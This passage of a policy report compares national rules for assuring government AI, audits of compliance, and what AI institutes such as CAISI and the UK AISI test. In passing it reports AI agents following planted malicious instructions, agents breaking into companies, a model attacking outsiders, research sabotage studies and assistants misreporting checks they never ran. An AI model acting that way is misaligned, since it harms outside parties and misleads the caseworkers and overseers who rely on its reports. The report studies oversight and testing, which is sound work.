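| Canada | Tests for bias and unfair outcomes, with no minimum score | Not named | Not named; departments monitor for unintended outcomes | Declared; a human must decide at Levels III and IV |
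| EU (from December 2027) | Provider tests, then declares a figure | Not named | Not named; "robustness" mainly means coping with errors and faults | Provider designs it; public body declares who does it |
| UK, civilian | Guidance recommends a test | Not named | Not named | Guidance recommends it |
| UK, defense | Must be demonstrated | Not among the principles | Partly, through reliable performance in new contexts | Declared, with qualified staff |
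| Australia | Declared in the assessment; the standard adds tests | Not named | Partly, through "intended purpose"; declared | Declared |
| China | Tests before launch, then monitoring | Not named | Partly, through "business scope"; controls on output | Declared "supportive" role; human review is one option |

Of the five properties, honesty is the one these governments' requirements cover least. Several governments require officials to tell the public that they use AI, or to explain its decisions, but these duties apply to the officials rather than the model. A department can accurately explain how its assistant works without knowing whether the assistant is honest with caseworkers.

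### Do departments comply?

The best evidence comes from audits of actual systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit found in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) that only three of the nine met all its basic requirements for governance, privacy, data and models, and IT security. Not all nine used AI, and the sample was too small to estimate a national rate. In a wider 2024 survey, the court counted 433 AI systems in the central government, about 5% of which appeared in the public register of algorithms.

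Britain has had a similar problem with publication. Central departments are supposed to publish a record of each algorithmic tool they use in decisions or with the public. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that they had published only 33 records by that January. Nobody knows how many records there should have been, but a government the size of Britain's has far more than 33 such tools.

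Canada's record is uneven. The immigration department (IRCC) had published seven assessments by December 2023, according to its reply to a parliamentary question, *CIMM* (2023). The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* found that nearly half of published assessments came from one department, and that departments had left some of the early ones to IT staff. Either that department automates much more than the others, or the others publish less than they should. A public register of automated systems would help show which explanation is right. People whom the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat consulted during an earlier review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making asked for such a register, along with stronger oversight, better assessments and a study of whether the existing requirements work. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*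 (2024) later proposed that departments sign reports on their compliance.

These figures mostly measure whether a document exists. Only the Dutch audit of nine algorithms compared the paperwork with the systems themselves.

### When assessments become paperwork

The main objection to these requirements is that officials learn to treat them as paperwork. A project team usually writes the assessment of its own project, often after its managers have announced it, and gains nothing from finding a serious problem. Officials also copy wording. ANU Cybernetics' *Artificial intelligence transparency statement*, part of a university project that tracks what Australian agencies publish about their AI, marks some sentences as "template language". Copying may be harmless in a sentence that describes the national policy, but it would be worrying in a description of an agency's own risks.

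Advocates think assurance cases can do better. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) proposes requiring safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety, for advanced AI in the federal government, with safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation.

Aviation also has an example of a safety case that failed. In September 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although its safety case had been completed the year before. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and had missed the danger that caused the fire. Most people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway, so the work became a paperwork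 exercise. An official who already uses a chatbot every day could just as easily assume that it is safe.

Defenders of assessments can reply that they cover questions no test can answer, such as whether the law permits a use, whether a wrong decision is reversible and who will hear an appeal. Assessments can also change what a department does. For example, a Canadian project that reaches Level III needs a human to make the final decision. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Anyone can read and dispute PSPC's claim that pay advice barely affects people's economic interests.

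That reply is convincing for harms that a careful reader can foresee, but not for facts about a model's behavior. For example, someone has to run the housing assistant and check whether it opened the bank statements, because a reader can't tell that from a form.

The easiest improvement would be to have Canada's peer reviewers do that, since they already have one to three months and, where possible, access to the model. A reviewer could run the missing-bank-statement honesty test on 50 files, but none of the rules in the table clearly requires even a test that small.

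## What national AI institutes test, and whether buyers use the results

National AI institutes regularly run models, whereas Canada's peer reviewers may never run the model they review. The institutes employ specialists and often get access to a model before the public does. A housing agency could save a lot of work by using the institutes' results, if it can see them and they cover what it needs to know.

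An institute can play three roles for a government buyer:

| Role | What the institute does | What the buyer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Explains how to design, run and interpret tests | Run the tests |
| Tester | Runs tests and reports the results | Decide whether the results apply to its own system |
| Gatekeeper | Can stop a purchase with a bad result | Test whatever the institute lets through |

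CAISI mainly advises US agencies, while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) mainly tests models. Neither is known to have the power to stop a government purchase.

### CAISI's agreement with GSA

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the AI Safety Institute and recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, not only machines smarter than people. President Trump has told agencies to use the term that way, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

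The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to support the science of evaluating AI and publish guidelines that help federal agencies "conduct their own evaluations". This implies that agencies will test the AI they use rather than leave all testing to the institute.

On March 18, 2026, CAISI signed an agreement to support USAi, the platform on which GSA lets federal agencies try out AI models and adopt them. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) and GSA's own announcement promise:

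- tools and advice to help GSA evaluate advanced models;
- help with choosing benchmarks and interpreting the scores;
- hands-on testing in real federal workflows;
- guidelines and checklists that other agencies can use before they deploy AI;
- tools for measuring how well AI performs after deployment.

CAISI will help develop ways to evaluate "performance, security, and functionality within real-world user workflows". The reference to workflows is the most promising part, because a caseworker who tried the housing assistant on 20 real files might notice that its search tool fetches last year's income table. A benchmark score for the assistant's model wouldn't reveal that error.

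"Performance" surely includes accuracy, and "functionality", read generously, could include whether an assistant keeps to its assigned task. Neither announcement mentions honesty, although GSA had just published a draft contract clause that named truthfulness as something the government could assess.

It is unclear how much the two agencies have delivered. A GSA spokesman didn't respond to a reporter's questions about how the agency was evaluating models, what the rubric would look like and whether it would publish the assessments, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. The checklists would be most useful now, because the clause that became mandatory in October gives many agencies the right to test models, but few of them have the staff to do it.

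### What CAISI's own evaluations measure

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation that came fairly close to addressing a buyer's concerns. It compared the performance, cost and security of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with those of American models. In one test, researchers planted malicious instructions for AI agents to find. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow them than agents running on leading American models. That result should matter to a benefits agency, but the test measured only resistance to attack, so it doesn't show whether an agent keeps to its task when nobody interferes.

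CAISI also counted how often the models repeated misleading narratives from the Chinese Communist Party. That is closer to a test of truth-seeking than of honesty.

More recent work has focused on misuse. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with CAISI. It covers chemistry, a subject the government chose, and measures how much a model could help a novice. Its 600 questions have both harmless and harmful applications. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which were generally about 50% accurate. The best reached about 67%.

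Models often answered questions even after identifying a possible harmful use. The researchers had expected them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but Scale's research lead told FedScoop that they found no such pattern. An agency that wants an assistant for its chemists could use that finding when it writes its own refusal test.

Scale kept the questions secret from developers. Its policy head, Max Fenkell, said the company could build similar tests in other fields to give the government "a true governmentwide testing capacity". However, Scale is not entirely independent of the companies whose models it tests, because Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025.

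In November 2026 NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the help a model gives people beyond what they could do without it. The draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

Research on uplift measures what a malicious user could do with a model's help. This is important for national security but of limited use to a housing agency, which needs to know what the model will do when its users are well-meaning and busy.

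### NIST's platform for blind tests

Another part of NIST has started a program that could suit public buyers better. The AI Technology Evaluation, announced on July 27, 2026, lets developers test their models on data they have never seen. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), NIST will provide exclusive data for grading the models. Participation is voluntary.

The program is also open to organizations that have data but no model. A housing agency could in principle remove names and addresses from closed cases, submit them, and have NIST run several vendors' models on them. The vendors would not see the cases, so the agency could reuse them.

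Pooling would also allow larger tests. Six offices that apply the same rules could each contribute 200 cases, giving them the 1,200 that the housing agency needed to detect a two-point fall in accuracy.

None of this is likely to happen soon. The program's first three tasks are all image analysis, in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). NIST plans four phases and will accept very few outside tests in the first and a small number in the second. The program compares how well models perform, so an agency that wanted to test honesty would have to design the files for that purpose, for instance by leaving out the bank statements.

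### Testing before release under the June 2026 order

CAISI also tests models before release, by agreement with the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have provided early access since 2024, and many other leading developers have followed, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida.

In June 2026 President Trump added a separate arrangement that gives intelligence and security agencies the main roles. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns the work to the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). They consult several other officials, including the commerce secretary, who acts through NIST's director.

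The arrangement works in four steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities.
2. They set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, whom the government helps select.

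The order expressly does not authorize a mandatory license. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

The White House finished the framework in early August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, says the tests measure offensive hacking ability and notes that the announcement came weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. A test of hacking ability could have shown that those agents were capable of a break-in, but not whether they would attempt one without being asked, which was the real failure in those incidents. Researchers call a model's tendency to act in a certain way its propensity. For the housing agency, propensity matters much more than capability, because closing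 an application takes no special skill and any assistant with access to that function can do it.

### Who sees the findings

The administration has kept nearly everything about the framework secret. In August it withheld the document, the test metrics and the date companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and in September received 132 pages, almost all of them redacted (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the group (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

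The government could keep its test questions secret and still say which models it has tested, which risks it looked for and which agencies receive the results.

It is unclear whether agencies that deploy the models see any findings. The order directs the testers to share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" and doesn't mention agencies as buyers. It doesn't forbid sharing with buyers, but a developer's access agreement can include nondisclosure terms. Officials without a security clearance couldn't read classified results in any case.

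The Defense Department has a better chance of learning what the tests found, because it includes the NSA and runs GenAI.mil. It is not publicly known whether the NSA's testers talk to the people who choose models for GenAI.mil. The same order tells Homeland Security to help agencies get covered frontier models for cyber defense where appropriate, so an agency could receive a powerful model without seeing the government's test results.

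### A gate for releases

Critics argue that the government has become a gatekeeper despite the order's wording. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them temporarily from public use. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by July 8 the administration had cleared a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the result "voluntary" in name only. The center, a liberal advocacy group, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to a president having this power without public rules or court review.

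The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) reached a similar conclusion. It also objected that the government had justified the export controls with verbal evidence and no report of an expert-led evaluation. Anthropic claimed that it had worked with officials to test the model and that they had assured it the model was safe.

If that account is right, the government's strongest known action against a model was not based on any documented test. An agency buying a model therefore can't infer that a withdrawn model did badly on a test, or that one on general sale did well. Even a rigorous gate would show only that a model is safe enough to release, not that it is honest with caseworkers.

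### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government set up its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and studies the risks of advanced AI. Like CAISI, it depends on developers' cooperation for early access to their models.

AISI also works on misuse, but it has studied how models tend to behave in much more depth. Its researchers have tested whether models would sabotage research, simulated the conditions in which Mythos 5 attacked outsiders, and examined how well people can still monitor a model's reasoning. Its reports are therefore some of the best public evidence on goal robustness and human oversight.

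No published British rule appears to require a department to get or read an AISI result before it buys a model, so a department that ignored a very negative AISI report would not obviously break any purchasing rule. The AI Playbook advises departments to test products themselves.

There are informal routes between AISI and government buyers. In July 2025 AISI's parent department signed a memorandum with OpenAI covering the use of AI in public services and the sharing of technical information with AISI. Officials working on the two subjects are in the same department and can talk to each other. AISI also acts as an adviser by providing Inspect, its free software for running evaluations. A British benefits office could use Inspect to run its own test files through an assistant and score the answers, though someone would still have to write the files.

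The US framework could make AISI's job harder. In October 2026 it was still unclear whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Most of the leading developers are American. If they couldn't give AISI early access, it could test their models only after release, when a British department might already be using them.

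Singapore's GovTech, which builds much of the government's software, offers public-sector teams a service called Litmus for testing their own AI applications. A team can test its finished chatbot instead of just the model inside it. The tests mainly cover safety and security, so a team whose chatbot passes would still know little about whether the chatbot reports its own work honestly.

### Can a buyer leave these tests to the specialists?

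The manager of a small housing office could make a reasonable case for not testing honesty or goal robustness at all. AISI and the developers have expert staff, access to early versions and years of practice, while the office has 300 closed cases and perhaps one analyst. GSA itself hopes that its partnership with CAISI will keep agencies from duplicating each other's efforts. The manager's case depends on four premises:

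1. Developers and institutes test for these failures.
2. Their tests cover the version that the office will use.
3. The results reach the office.
4. The office may act on them.

Tests exist for at least some leading models. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra's work under two descriptions, AISI has simulated unauthorized attacks, and academic researchers have given models reasons to lie. A White House accord may lead to more tests. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord's voluntary safety commitments on September 29, 2026. The commitments include independent audits and protections against AI getting into systems without authorization, according to The Straits Times. Trump also plans a ten-person oversight board. But a small vendor that sells a retrained open-weight model to housing offices hasn't signed any such commitments,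 and no institute may ever have examined its product.

The case is weakest on **coverage of the deployed version**. Institutes often test a model before its developer has finished it, or with some safeguards switched off. The armed forces use ChatGPT Mil and national security agencies have used Claude Gov, which differ from the commercial versions. The housing assistant adds its own instructions, search tool and permissions. These differences can make the deployed version behave better or worse than the one tested. A model that attacked outsiders when it had open internet access can't do so from an assistant with no internet connection. But if an assistant's instructions require every draft to confirm a check, it may report checks falsely even though the model was honest in a laboratory.

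A simple calculation shows how much an institute's test could still be worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model itself is prone to misreporting its checks, and a separate 10% chance that the vendor's configuration makes the assistant do so. The chance that at least one fault is present is 19%. Suppose also that a test detects 60% of the faults it covers and never raises a false alarm. If a fault has probability *p* and a test detects it with probability *d*, the chance that it is still there after a pass is:

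*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

The institute's test covers only the model, while the agency's covers the whole assistant.

| Evidence | Chance that the assistant is prone to misreporting its checks |
|---|---|
| No test | 19% |
| The model passes the institute's test | 14% |
| The assistant passes the agency's test | 9% |
| Both pass, if the tests err independently | 6% |

The inputs are invented. A specialist institute would probably detect more faults in the model than an agency could, but even a perfect test of the model would leave the 10% chance of a fault in the configuration.

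**Only some results reach buyers.** Anyone can read AISI's public reports and the developers' system cards, but contracting officers have to know these exist and match them to the right model version. Classified results probably don't reach civilian offices. OMB allows agencies to ask vendors for the vendors' own evaluation results but doesn't require it. The Pentagon's assessment framework, due in June 2027, must include procedures for using other agencies' assessments, and civilian agencies could use similar procedures. GSA could start by listing public evaluations beside each model on USAi, with the exact version each one tested.

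**Freedom to act** is the best supported of the four, at least after the purchase. GSA's clause lets the government suspend a model at any time, and OMB requires agencies to stop a high-impact use that no longer complies with the minimum practices. The office has less freedom before the purchase, because US law requires an agency to judge proposals in a competitive purchase solely on the factors named in the solicitation. If the solicitation mentions only accuracy, price and security, the office can't easily reject the best-scoring vendor because AISI has reported that the vendor's model deceives people. It would first have to amend the solicitation, which takes time and invites complaints.

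So the office should decide what it wants to know before it invites offers. It could list the assistant's honesty about its own work as a factor, ask each vendor for any outside evaluation of it, and reserve the right to check the finished assistant. It can then use the specialists' reports to help choose what to check. With one analyst and a few weeks, the office can't repeat AISI's research, but it can take one failure that AISI found and see whether the assistant fails the same way on 100 housing files.
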